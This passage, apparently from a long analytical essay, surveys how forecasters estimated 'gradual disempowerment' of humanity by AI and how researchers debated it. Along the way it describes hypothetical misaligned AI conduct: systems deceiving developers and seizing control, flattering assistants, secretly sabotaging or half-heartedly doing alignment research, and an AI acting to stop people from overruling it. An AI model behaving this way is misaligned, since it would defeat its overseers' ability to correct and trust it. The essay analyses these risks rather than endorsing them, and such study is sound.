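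However, readers couldn't derive a probability of existential catastrophe from this classification. It covers any harm to a whole society, including a hiring algorithm that shuts innocent people out of work because they resemble past offenders. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Critch and Russell's scheme doesn't explicitly consider the killing of all humans, even though their own story could end that way.

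The last of these predecessors, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), appeared a year before the gradual disempowerment paper. It contrasted "decisive" catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, disinformation, mass surveillance and lost jobs. Each harm is survivable, but together they weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Kasirzadeh treated accumulative catastrophe as a separate category, but she used "risk" mainly to mean a cause of catastrophe and left the probabilities for others to investigate.

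Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment are both slow, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats them together as a "new class" of scenarios. But Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions breaking down, whereas in gradual disempowerment institutions may work better than ever while people lose their say in what those institutions do. So a forecaster who in 2024 allowed for the collapse of a society damaged by AI had not necessarily allowed for a prosperous society that no longer needs its members.

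### What the older estimates covered

So several versions of the scenario were in print well before 2025. But none of these writers had published a probability for it alone, and the best-known estimates of AI risk from those years only partly covered slow losses of influence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the most explicit calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

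65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The first three are the chances that by 2070 it becomes possible to build AI systems capable enough to matter, that people have strong incentives to build them, and that it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than superficially attractive ones that do. The last three are the chances that some systems seek power in harmful ways, that this grows until all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the six steps.

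Carlsmith's 5% chance of AI permanently disempowering humanity covers some slow disempowerment but not all of it, which is easy to miss because "disempowerment" is the central word in his argument. In the premises as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists them, the power-seeking only has to disempower humanity "in aggregate", so many systems could each take a little power over many years. But the cause must be AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. The 5%, and the extra point or two, therefore exclude a future in which obedient systems do all the work and people lose their influence as a result. Carlsmith said which danger he was estimating, so anyone who took his number as the whole risk from AI would be misreading him. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who had been collecting such figures, warned that most of them aren't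 directly comparable and noted that Carlsmith's covers one type of scenario before 2070.

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) cover a wider range of risks. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, or 17%. He attributed about ten of those percentage points to unaligned AI and about three to engineered pandemics. Most of the remaining three or four came from other human-made risks and unforeseen ones. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he cautioned that the numbers were meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

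A slow loss of control to misaligned systems fits under Ord's "unaligned artificial intelligence". If the systems do what their users ask, the scenario fits best in Ord's catch-all for other and unforeseen risks. But that category was given only three or four percentage points, which also had to cover dangers unrelated to AI. If someone who had adopted Ord's figures came to think that gradual disempowerment with obedient AI had a 5% chance of happening this century, they would have to raise their estimate of total risk, because part of the 5% would come from futures they had expected to turn out well.

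It is also unclear whether Ord's definition allows for a slow catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes him as using "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, "the point where we failed", and takes this to mean something abrupt. That reading may be too strict, because a gradual process can have a point of no return that nobody notices at the time but that could later be seen as decisive. Still, a forecaster who pictured catastrophes as events would have been less likely to think of one with no obvious date.

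A question about the outcome alone avoids these difficulties. For instance, the research group AI Impacts included a question in its surveys of AI researchers about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, without specifying how it would come about. An answer to such a question formally includes gradual disempowerment, whether or not the respondent had it in mind.

### A survey that divided up the risk

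The best evidence of what specialists had in mind comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent people in AI safety and governance, most of them at leading research organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe had occurred because of AI, then estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it.

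One scenario was the familiar takeover by a single hostile superintelligence. Two others, the slow decline and the sudden breakdown, came from Christiano's piece. The remaining two named scenarios were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also give probability to "other scenarios", and the organisers asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

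| Scenario, supposing an AI catastrophe has occurred | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

Specialists had therefore assigned a real share of the risk to a slow loss of influence more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues named it. They rated Christiano's slow decline about as likely as the hostile superintelligence scenario that dominated the field's early literature. If someone put the total chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, the median answers would imply about 3% for the slow decline and 5% for everything not on the list.

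It is harder to say how much of that was gradual disempowerment. The questionnaire described the slow decline as AI systems pursuing easily measured goals "rather than the goals humans actually care about", so that people permanently lose some influence over the future. This description is broader than gradual disempowerment because it includes losing only "some" influence, which is much milder than losing nearly all of it. It is also narrower, because it covers only losses caused by AI systems with the wrong goals and excludes cases where a takeover also occurs. A respondent who expected people to lose power gradually and AI systems then to take the rest by force would have had to choose one of the takeover options.

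A version with obedient AI would have belonged under "other scenarios", which received the largest share of any option. But that category was broad, so its share doesn't show how much probability specialists gave this version. It also had to cover a small group of people using AI to take power, unless respondents counted that as misuse. And the survey's definition of an AI catastrophe included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. One commenter complained that this lumps together the dangers of using too much AI and too little. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett defended the definition but agreed that they should have made it clearer. Some respondents described what they meant by "other", and the three researchers said most of those scenarios had no public write-up at the time. The production web appeared in print only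 the following year, so one of those scenarios could have been something like it, but we can't tell from the published summary.

The averages also hide how little the respondents agreed. Nearly all of them (96%) gave at least one option a probability of 10% or less, yet every option received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. By 2020, the field had arguably recognized a slow loss of influence as a risk, though many individual researchers gave it little weight.

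### For whom was the scenario new?

For many specialists, awareness seems to have grown before 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett observed that almost all the scenarios other than hostile superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. They found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since they began working in the field, and suggested that other scenarios might have gained the probability it lost. That would match the forecaster in the previous section, who moves probability between catastrophes and keeps the same total, but the survey can't confirm it. Respondents had to assume a catastrophe and estimate each scenario's share of it. Those shares always add up to 100%, so a newly discovered scenario reduces the others' shares even if the total risk has also gone up.

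Specialists who had a place for the scenario may still have given it too little weight. In 2002 Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias". People's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, so they may underrate dull catastrophes compared with dramatic ones. He thought that correcting for this would shift probability towards the dull ones and might also raise the total probability of catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment would be a dull catastrophe, since it would proceed through things like procurement decisions and tax receipts. The bias is therefore a reason to check an old estimate of its probability, but it can't show how far off the estimate was.

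The scenario was new to people whose estimates covered only takeover. Some had borrowed a figure like Carlsmith's and treated it as the total risk from AI, while others had learned about AI risk from stories of rebellious machines and assumed that obedient ones would be safe. Both had implicitly included the probability of gradual disempowerment in their probability of no catastrophe, so they should raise their total risk estimate if the argument convinces them. This group is probably much larger than the readership of Critch or Christiano.

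Most specialists fall somewhere between these cases. They knew the idea that people could lose control slowly, but they knew it best from Christiano, who presented it as a consequence of failing to solve intent alignment. The survey used the same framing. A specialist who assigned a 3% probability to that version and none to a version with obedient AI had counted only part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. The rest deserves some probability only if people could lose control while their AI systems do what they want. In 2021, Critch and Christiano were already disputing whether that could happen.

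## Can it happen if AI systems do what their users want?

If gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI, an estimate of all the harm misaligned AI might do already includes it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can happen without misaligned AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers manage to align AI with its users and makers. Other researchers objected soon after Kulveit and colleagues' paper came out, mostly in online discussions, where several of its authors replied.

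### A loyal adviser for everyone

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, developed the objection furthest. He doubts that the scenario is plausible if each AI system faithfully serves the person it works for, which researchers call "single-single alignment", and if achieving this takes few resources. He expects AI to make good representation so cheap that anyone could have an agent looking after their money and political interests. People start out with nearly all the world's wealth and influence, and their agents would use it on their behalf.

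This draws on Christiano's "strategy-stealing" argument, which is named after proofs about board games where one player can do at least as well as the other by borrowing the other's strategy. Christiano argues that people could use equally capable aligned systems to do anything an unaligned system could do to gain influence over the long-term future. A group that holds 30% of the world's resources should therefore expect to end up with roughly 30% of the influence, even if nobody cooperates with it. Greenblatt adds that this applies to people only to the extent that they save their resources instead of spending them.

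The agents would also warn people. Greenblatt expects that if a company were considering an arrangement that would eventually leave no human in charge, somebody would ask an AI adviser where it would lead, hear the answer and choose something else. Self-interest is enough to motivate this, because shareholders and board members want to keep their own power and will vote accordingly. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, everyone else could restrain them through the courts, and at worst those organisations would take part of the world's resources.

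Christiano had made a similar argument in 2021, in reply to Critch's production web, a story in which automated companies end up trading among themselves and stop needing people. Christiano thought that if the companies' AI managers really served their human shareholders, they would notice that things were going badly for humans in the long run and coordinate to prevent it. The managers in the story don't do this, which suggests that they were misaligned all along. On this view, if people end up destitute or dead after having every opportunity to change course, that is evidence that their AI systems weren't serving them.

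Greenblatt thinks that war or engineered diseases could kill a great many people, and that power could be extremely unequal among the survivors. He also accepts that, in principle, people pursuing power could do one another so much damage that none of them kept any. But he sees no plausible way for that to happen while AI stays aligned, and he doesn't think the paper describes one.

### Would people take the advice?

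Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was torn about Greenblatt's argument and set out both sides. For the pessimistic side, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI system built to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. For example, Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would hurt the country. He introduced them anyway. A brilliant AI economist would probably have had no more influence on him than the human ones.

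Byrnes's other examples involve people who choose the adviser or the question badly. Religious fundamentalists who hear that an AI system talks people out of their faith will use a different one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials made it illegal for some laboratories to test people for the virus. People could see that this was a mistake without help from a superintelligent machine, but officials weren't asking whether it was one. Byrnes suspects that they were asking what the standard procedure was, or which decision was least likely to embarrass them, and an obedient AI system would have answered those questions very well.

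These examples make it harder to infer from a terrible outcome that the AI was misaligned. People often want things that conflict. Someone may want to live a long life and also want nobody to question their beliefs, and a system that respects the second wish is still doing what its user wants, even if the user dies as a result. A developer could instead build a system that gives more weight to the wishes people would endorse on reflection. But Byrnes points out that the wisdom then comes from the developer, and the system is steering its users more than obeying them. Unwise users might also refuse to buy it.

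According to the strategy-stealing argument, people who follow good advice keep their influence, even if others ignore it and lose theirs. In Christiano's example, unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to gaining influence, while humans hold 99% and devote only a tenth of it. The AI ends up with about 10% of the influence, and humans, having lost some influence once, keep the rest. One participant in the discussion applied this to people who won't listen to their advisers, and suggested that if only 1% of people listened, humanity might keep about a hundredth of the control it could have had. The participant didn't consider this total disempowerment, but it is close to relative disempowerment.

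Byrnes replied that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone acts wisely. If half the decision-makers in an AI race let their assistants negotiate a treaty to end it, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race goes on. The half who tried to negotiate have done nothing wrong, but they still face the same pressure to cut corners.

Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he tries to make the best case for it in a world that has solved alignment. In his scenario, nobody gets the warning. Companies know how to build truthful AI, but they sell flattering AI because customers prefer it and because truthful systems make the company look bad. They then deceive themselves about what they are selling, so even their own staff have no honest adviser. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he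 did not think the risk was large. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. A company's employees would also have strong reasons to keep an honest model for their own use.

His reply is good if the danger is that nobody can get honest advice. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes, whose examples are people who could have had honest advice and didn't want it.

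### Systems that serve institutions

Kulveit objected to a different assumption of Greenblatt's, that AI systems will serve individual people. Companies and government departments develop and deploy most AI, and he expects them to align it with their own interests. He also thinks these institutions serve people less reliably than they seem to. A chief executive or prime minister gets money and status from an institution and in return does what keeps it strong, usually sincerely believing that this is best. If AI systems do the same without needing money or status, the institution could keep its power for longer than any of the humans in it.

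In this world, people might not have a loyal AI adviser. Kulveit imagines someone asking a polite, law-abiding AI system whether their country is heading for gradual disempowerment. The system replies that it is, and that avoiding it would take a massive reform of the government. But it says it can't help to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other systems loyal to the government are watching it, so it offers mental health advice instead. Kulveit also doubts that developers are even aiming for single-single alignment, since today's systems follow their makers' rules as well as their users' requests.

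Greenblatt agrees that it would be dangerous to align every AI system as firmly as possible with something like a non-profit's mission, but he doesn't expect anyone to do it. The people who run an organisation would give away their own power by doing so, and he thinks nearly all of them are too savvy to do that.

Kulveit's reply to Davidson explains why officials might do it anyway. The United States government's AI systems could answer to the state in general, and the humans in office would gradually end up rubber-stamping the systems' decisions. Or the systems could answer to one person, such as the president. That would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. So a country that is careful to avoid a dictatorship might build the kind of system that Greenblatt thinks nobody would want.

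Davidson wasn't persuaded. He asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. He also asked why the systems, if they really served the state, wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people.

Kulveit's choice between an impersonal state and a dictator also leaves out how democracies work now. Civil servants answer to ministers within the limits of the law, courts can overrule the ministers, and voters can replace them. Nothing obvious prevents a country from designing AI systems to work under the same rules. But those rules work today partly because human civil servants can resign, leak documents or refuse orders, and a country would have to find substitutes for these checks. Greenblatt's reply is also limited, because the people he expects to hold on to power are shareholders, board members and officials, whose good sense might protect only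 a small part of humanity.

### What it costs to stay in charge

David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, thinks competition would disempower even people who understand the danger. In his simple model, two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A's humans tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's humans ask for the same thing, but on the condition that they stay in charge. Team A's AI can do anything team B's can, plus whatever team B's condition rules out. Krueger predicts that team A will survive but its humans will lose power, even though no AI system has disobeyed anyone.

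Greenblatt questioned why only one team should survive, and he thought B had given its AI a poor instruction. B could instead ask the AI to make the humans themselves as powerful as possible in the long run. An aligned system could then build and invest just as aggressively as A's, provided it let the humans decide in the end what to do with the proceeds. If alignment is solved, B would give up almost nothing, because keeping the humans alive in the meantime would take a tiny fraction of its resources.

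What if alignment isn't solved yet? Then B has to pay what researchers call an alignment tax, which is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make its AI aligned. Greenblatt put rough numbers on this. Two companies race, and B's starting position is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. B spends an extra month on alignment, which has a 50% chance of working. It now needs to have started more than a month ahead, and the chance of that is 2/6. So the chance that B wins with aligned AI is

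2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Without the tax it would have been about 1/2. Greenblatt accepts that this is a serious loss but thinks B takes it only once. If the work succeeds, B's systems will help align their successors. If B fails, he would blame B's misaligned AI and its reckless competitor rather than call the result gradual disempowerment.

Krueger expects that making sure AI systems are aligned will keep putting developers at a competitive disadvantage. Even if a system is perfectly aligned, it would be irresponsible to trust it without strong evidence, and he expects that evidence to be extremely expensive. Developers who check a system only briefly before releasing it will therefore beat those who check it thoroughly. He also describes an obedient system that offers to build its owner a more powerful successor. The successor would keep the owner competitive, but there is only a 90% chance that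 it would be aligned. An owner who is afraid of losing may well accept. If owners accept ten such offers in a row, and the chances are independent, the probability that all ten successors are aligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Slightly slower growth can eventually set a cautious group back far more than a large one-time loss. Suppose a cautious group and a careless group start with equal resources. If the cautious group loses a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, it keeps 47% of the total permanently. If it instead loses nothing at the start but grows by 4% a month while the careless group grows by 5%, its share falls to 24% after ten years and 1% after forty.

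Neither side has much evidence about which kind of tax to expect. Greenblatt can argue that the tax would end because aligned systems can do alignment research, while Krueger can argue that each new generation of systems needs checking. But Krueger's example of the risky successor weakens his own side's case, because it begins with an obedient AI system but a misaligned one does the damage. A forecaster who has estimated the risk from misaligned AI may already have counted it.

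Duvenaud puts less weight on the cost of alignment and more on whether people can cooperate. He grants that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. But he argues that even perfectly loyal representatives may fail to solve collective action problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. He imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also compete to be the first to make an irrevocable threat, and the weaker governments might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear of losing out under it later. Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together, and he says he isn't certain which.

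He also offers an analogy in which some monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a human city, and a few of them have human advocates who sincerely look after their interests. The advocates can't make money as freely as people who work for themselves, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

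The analogy changes Greenblatt's assumption. Many of the humans in the city don't represent any monkey, so they correspond to AI systems that don't represent any person. If institutions owned such systems, as Kulveit expects, the analogy would be a fair warning. It doesn't show that people would lose if every system loyally represented a person. The arms race is a better test of that because every diplomat in it is loyal, but Duvenaud leaves its outcome open.

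### An old trend with a familiar ending

David Manheim, who also researches AI risk, accepts much of the paper but thinks it makes the danger sound newer than it is. Companies and bureaucracies have long been taking influence away from people. Governments, for example, pursue economic growth and ignore how unequally people share the gains. People have done well so far, though in his view that isn't because the institutions were well aligned with them. He considers most of the process an old trend and only its end distinctive, when the last humans stop taking part in decisions. Manheim argues that this last step requires AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, which would make it an ordinary alignment failure.

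He supports this by listing what restrains companies now. They can do only what they can persuade their staff to do, whistleblowers can expose them, and anyone who blatantly breaks the law has to worry about the consequences. An AI system that overcame those limits would look much like the rogue systems that researchers have always worried about.

Duvenaud replied with the paper's main point, that people lose bargaining power once institutions no longer need them. He concedes that needing people never strictly limited how badly an institution could treat them.

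This explains why the old trend could go much further than before. Whether the last step is an alignment failure depends on the standard, and Manheim and the paper use different ones. For example, a food company's AI might do everything its managers ask. If they ask for higher profits, the company might stop supplying a region where people can no longer pay. The AI would be aligned with the managers, since it did what they asked, but misaligned by Manheim's standard because it helped leave people without food.

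### One future, two categories

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit also argues that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment if an aligned AI system is one that "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that it can't if alignment means carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want together if they knew more and had thought for longer.

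Researchers use standards all along this range. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets aside a very low standard, which developers meet if their AI can perform a single extraordinary technical feat with less than a 50% chance of killing everyone. It also sets aside a very high standard, which requires confidence that the solution will keep working for systems as intelligent as physics allows.

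Several of the futures in this debate change category depending on the standard:

| What happens | Aligned if AI does what its developer wants? | Aligned if AI serves humanity's considered interests? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems deceive their developers and seize control | No | No |
| A ministry's AI serves the ministry while citizens lose their say | Yes | No |
| An assistant flatters people, as its developer intended, and never warns them | Yes | No |
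| Diplomats loyal to rival governments keep an arms race going | Yes | No |

By the demanding standard, gradual disempowerment is only misalignment, but so is almost any bad future with powerful AI in it. Someone who uses that standard but had only deceptive systems in mind when they estimated the risk still has to add the chance of futures like the one with the obedient ministry, whatever they call them.

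The disagreement is about more than the meaning of a word. Greenblatt was talking about systems aligned with their designers' intentions, which is close to Kulveit's modest standard, and he still thinks some people would keep control. Davidson also said he disagreed after Kulveit explained which meaning he had in mind. If AI settles conflicts between its developer's wishes as well as a fairly competent human would, Davidson is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another participant found this odd, because AI that obedient wouldn't be seeking power either. Davidson explained that he was comparing the risk of gradual disempowerment in a world with obedient AI to the overall risk of power-seeking AI.

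One commenter asked Kulveit whether the systems in Christiano's slow decline, which pursue whatever people can measure, clearly fall below Kulveit's modest standard for alignment. If they don't, then a specialist whose older estimate gave some probability to Christiano's story had already counted a future with AI that Kulveit would call aligned, even though Christiano wouldn't.

Duvenaud calls gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem". He expects that AI systems loyal to one person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem of disempowerment for whoever they serve. "Extension" is probably the better word if, as the paper holds, aligning each system isn't enough to align a society.

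Even a demanding standard might not protect human control if it refers only to people's welfare. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a capable AI system with a correctly specified welfare goal could still have a reason to make sure people never use their power to overrule it. Other researchers would aim for human control directly by making AI "corrigible". Such a system would extend what its user can do without making decisions in the user's place. One commenter on the paper compared this to having prosthetic legs instead of being carried in a sedan chair, and thought it would solve gradual disempowerment, but admitted that nobody is close to a technical plan for building it.

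### Misaligned AI that doesn't seek power

In a middle case, which Davidson considers the most distinctive version of the scenario, AI systems are persistently somewhat misaligned. They do well on tasks that people can check and less well on the rest, and they may take small liberties when they can get away with it, but they don't plot to gain power over the world. This doesn't count as an AI takeover, and an estimate like Carlsmith's would exclude it, although a forecast about "misaligned AI" in general would have included it.

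Davidson tried to imagine how AI systems that do what their users want could disempower everyone. In his story, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the leading companies' models for particular markets. Anyone who wants to keep up has to deploy superintelligent systems that return a little of the value they produce to their owners and divert more than 99% of it to purposes that are worthless to people. Owners become attached to ideas that excuse this, such as the idea that they have no right to judge an AI system that wants to make paperclips. They also stop caring about what will happen in twenty years. People who see the problem deploy less AI on principle, so they control a shrinking share of the economy.

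Davidson suggests several reasons why the people in charge might not coordinate to stop this. There are hundreds of them, and the loss doesn't hurt much, because humanity can waste most of what it could have achieved without anyone dying. Agreements are also hard to verify. Before one country's AI can trust another's, it has to inspect the other's training data and code. But the second country won't allow an inspection by an AI that nobody has verified either, since it might pass on secrets.

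Davidson concluded that the story is coherent but probably too extreme. Cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he doesn't expect that to happen in this future. He also expects fewer companies and countries to matter, which would make an agreement easier to reach.

### Would the middle case last?

Davidson mainly doubts that AI could stay somewhat misaligned for long enough for disempowerment to happen. While it was under way, people would have years to put millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. He therefore expects that either the systems are aligned enough to make some progress, with each improvement making the next generation better at alignment research, or they are so badly misaligned that they make hardly any. If they fail because they are secretly sabotaging the work, the danger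 is the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

The systems might also fail because they don't care about the research. A system could do whatever earns it a good score and no more, without hiding anything. Davidson thinks people would probably notice, since the systems wouldn't try to stop them from improving oversight. People would then try again, and might end up with properly aligned AI or with AI that does seek power. He allows that systems that are neither aligned nor power-seeking could persist through these attempts, but finds this less plausible than the alternatives.

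Even a small share of such a workforce could do a great deal, but it could be very good at most research and still be poor at the part that would end the middle case. By assumption, these systems are good at tasks that people can check. Researchers can check whether a new model passes a test, but they can't easily check whether it will serve people well in situations that nobody knows how to judge, which is where the systems already fall short. Davidson raises the related possibility that alignment gets harder as AI becomes more intelligent and takes on more complex work, in which case progress might only keep pace with the problem.

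Others in the discussion disagreed about how capable the systems would be at this kind of research. One suggested that companies might build AI that is weak at noticing and preventing gradual disempowerment, because the market doesn't reward that skill. Another answered that steady progress can still be fast, and that aligning AI closely with one person's wishes might take only months or a few years.

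If the research succeeded, it would make AI better at serving whoever it is meant to serve. A ministry that commissioned it would get systems more faithful to the ministry, and a company that sells flattery would get systems that flatter more reliably. So Davidson's argument could be right about the middle case, and Kulveit's scenario could still happen. Davidson partly accepts this. He thinks the idea of gradual disempowerment is most useful for worlds in which the middle case persists, and for worlds in which people know how to make AI truthful and aligned with human interests but choose not to.

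The risk also depends on whether alignment improves faster than AI is deployed. Davidson expects deploying AI across society to take years, while decently aligned AI could improve alignment quickly, so the systems would be very well aligned by the time they were everywhere. If deployment is faster or the research is slower, people could hand over their courts and armies to systems that are still only somewhat aligned. This middle case would do permanent harm if it lasted until people could no longer take back what they had handed over.

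## Would all humans lose power, or only most of them?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson finds it plausible that most people could gradually lose their influence, but sees little reason to think that everyone would. He argues that even if AI systems that do what their users want push most people out of the economy and politics, some people would still own those systems and give them orders. If those people kept their power, the outcome would be power concentration, and forecasters who had already allowed for that risk might have nothing to add to their forecast.

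### Why the owners might keep control

Davidson first argues that if AI does all the work, wages would disappear, but income would still go to the humans who own the machines, land and companies. They wouldn't need any skill to keep their wealth, since AI systems could invest it for them.

This could go wrong if AI systems began to earn their own money, but Davidson doubts they would keep much. Anyone with enough chips can copy an AI worker, so competition between copies would push AI wages down to roughly the cost of running them, leaving nothing to save. If AI systems did earn more, governments could tax that income at over 50% and give the money to people. He also sees no reason competition would force people to let AI own property. An owner can stay competitive by letting an AI system make as much money as possible without supervision, and still own the proceeds.

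One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes objected that the reasoning about wages would also imply that companies could never grow, because competition would make their costs equal to their revenue. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build lasting advantages, and AI systems might do the same. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but he expected them to come close.

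He then argues that people with money would also keep their influence over culture. AI systems might make nearly everything people read and watch, but people would still decide what sells. Some would fall for addictive or manipulative material, but they would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were doing well.

The last step concerns the state. Davidson accepts that a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them, but its leaders would still be there. He expects a few countries and AI companies to matter, with dozens of people in charge of them. These leaders would have aligned AI to advise them, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed fiercely, then take control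 of whatever the systems had won.

Davidson guessed that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Krueger objected that Davidson had examined the economy, culture and the state separately, when the paper's main point is that losses in one lead to losses in the others. Davidson answered that the same connections could preserve human power, since people start out with power in all three. Because these connections can work in either direction, a lot depends on whether human owners would keep their wealth.

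### What happened to the landed aristocracy

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares humanity to the aristocrats who owned most of the land and controlled politics in Europe before the Industrial Revolution. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, and the aristocrats had the capital. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force at best.

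Millidge thinks the aristocrats lost ground partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land earned a steady but limited return, while a good factory could earn far more and its owner could build another. The aristocrats could have sold their land, but buying a share of every new industry would have been hard. Most of the growth came from new firms, and many founders needed only a small loan to start and then expanded from their own profits, so they had little need to sell shares. An index fund today would also miss much of the growth of new firms, because it mostly tracks companies that are already large.

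Landlords also knew much less about factories than about farms. They could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything the land produced beyond what the farmer needed to live, because they knew what a field would yield. They couldn't tell what a factory on the same site would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain.

Small losses of this kind add up. If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1% in each round of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. If their share halves each round, they have about 3% of it left after five. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so an AI boom could make today's owners richer than ever while their share of the economy quickly shrinks. Millidge adds that owners might lose control even earlier, because managers usually know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know even more.

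Some readers disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. But rich heirs are compatible with Millidge's argument, because he expects relative disempowerment, in which most people live better than they do now but have less and less control.

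A more serious problem is that the aristocrats lost their position to industrialists, who were people with their own ambitions and a legal right to keep their profits. For the comparison to work, AI systems would also need some way to keep money or spend it on their own purposes. One reader pointed out that if the Industrial Revolution had had the equivalent of aligned AI, aristocrats with a given share of the capital would also have had the same share of industrialists and workers, all fully devoted to making the aristocrats richer. The aristocrats would probably have kept their position.

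Millidge partly agrees. He worries about independent AI agents that can copy themselves, trade and pay for their own operation, but he thinks companies have little economic reason to build them when obedient ones would be more useful. He still expects some to appear eventually, through mistakes, research, malicious developers or a slow increase in autonomy. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that today's owners will keep their power, but without independent AI, it implies that other people will replace them.

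A related exchange under Davidson's notes reached much the same conclusion. One participant observed that, even with an AI adviser, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another replied that the law would restrict investment by AI systems at least as strictly, so the gains would go to the few people who were allowed to invest.

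### Property, kings and figureheads

Kulveit replied differently to Davidson's notes, arguing that property feels secure to people in Britain or the United States only because the state enforces their rights to it, and that income from taxes on AI depends on the state too.

Davidson asked why depending on the state to protect what people own would be a bigger problem than it is now, since they already do. Another participant answered that a wage limits the damage. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pension may starve. This gives ordinary people good reason to worry, because their wealth would be only as safe as the government made it, but the people who run the government have less reason to.

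Kulveit uses the English monarchy to illustrate how people in powerful positions could lose power too. In the 13th century, English kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Today His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no real say in what the taxes are or how the money is spent. Similarly, AI systems could earn money and make decisions on behalf of shareholders and presidents, who would be less and less involved in either.

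The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar worry, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026): that within five, ten or twenty years "all humans", which would include leaders, will have no idea what is happening in finance, politics or science. But people can control things they don't understand. Patients who know nothing about medicine can still change doctors, though they may struggle to tell whether the new one is better. Leaders become figureheads only if they can no longer dismiss the AI systems that act for them, or no longer know when they should.

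One commenter objected that force, not gradual irrelevance, ended the power of kings. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. When James II also defied it, his opponents overthrew him and installed a king who accepted much less power. The American colonies then won their independence by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up their remaining power peacefully only after all this. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be a violent seizure of some countries, followed by the peaceful surrender of the others. That would be much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

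This is a strong objection to treating the British monarchy as an example of peaceful drift, although other elites did decline more peacefully. Millidge notes that aristocrats lost their dominance violently in many countries and peacefully in many others. The history shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it. But in both kinds of country the aristocrats' power went to other people, so we can't learn from this history whether humans could lose power altogether.

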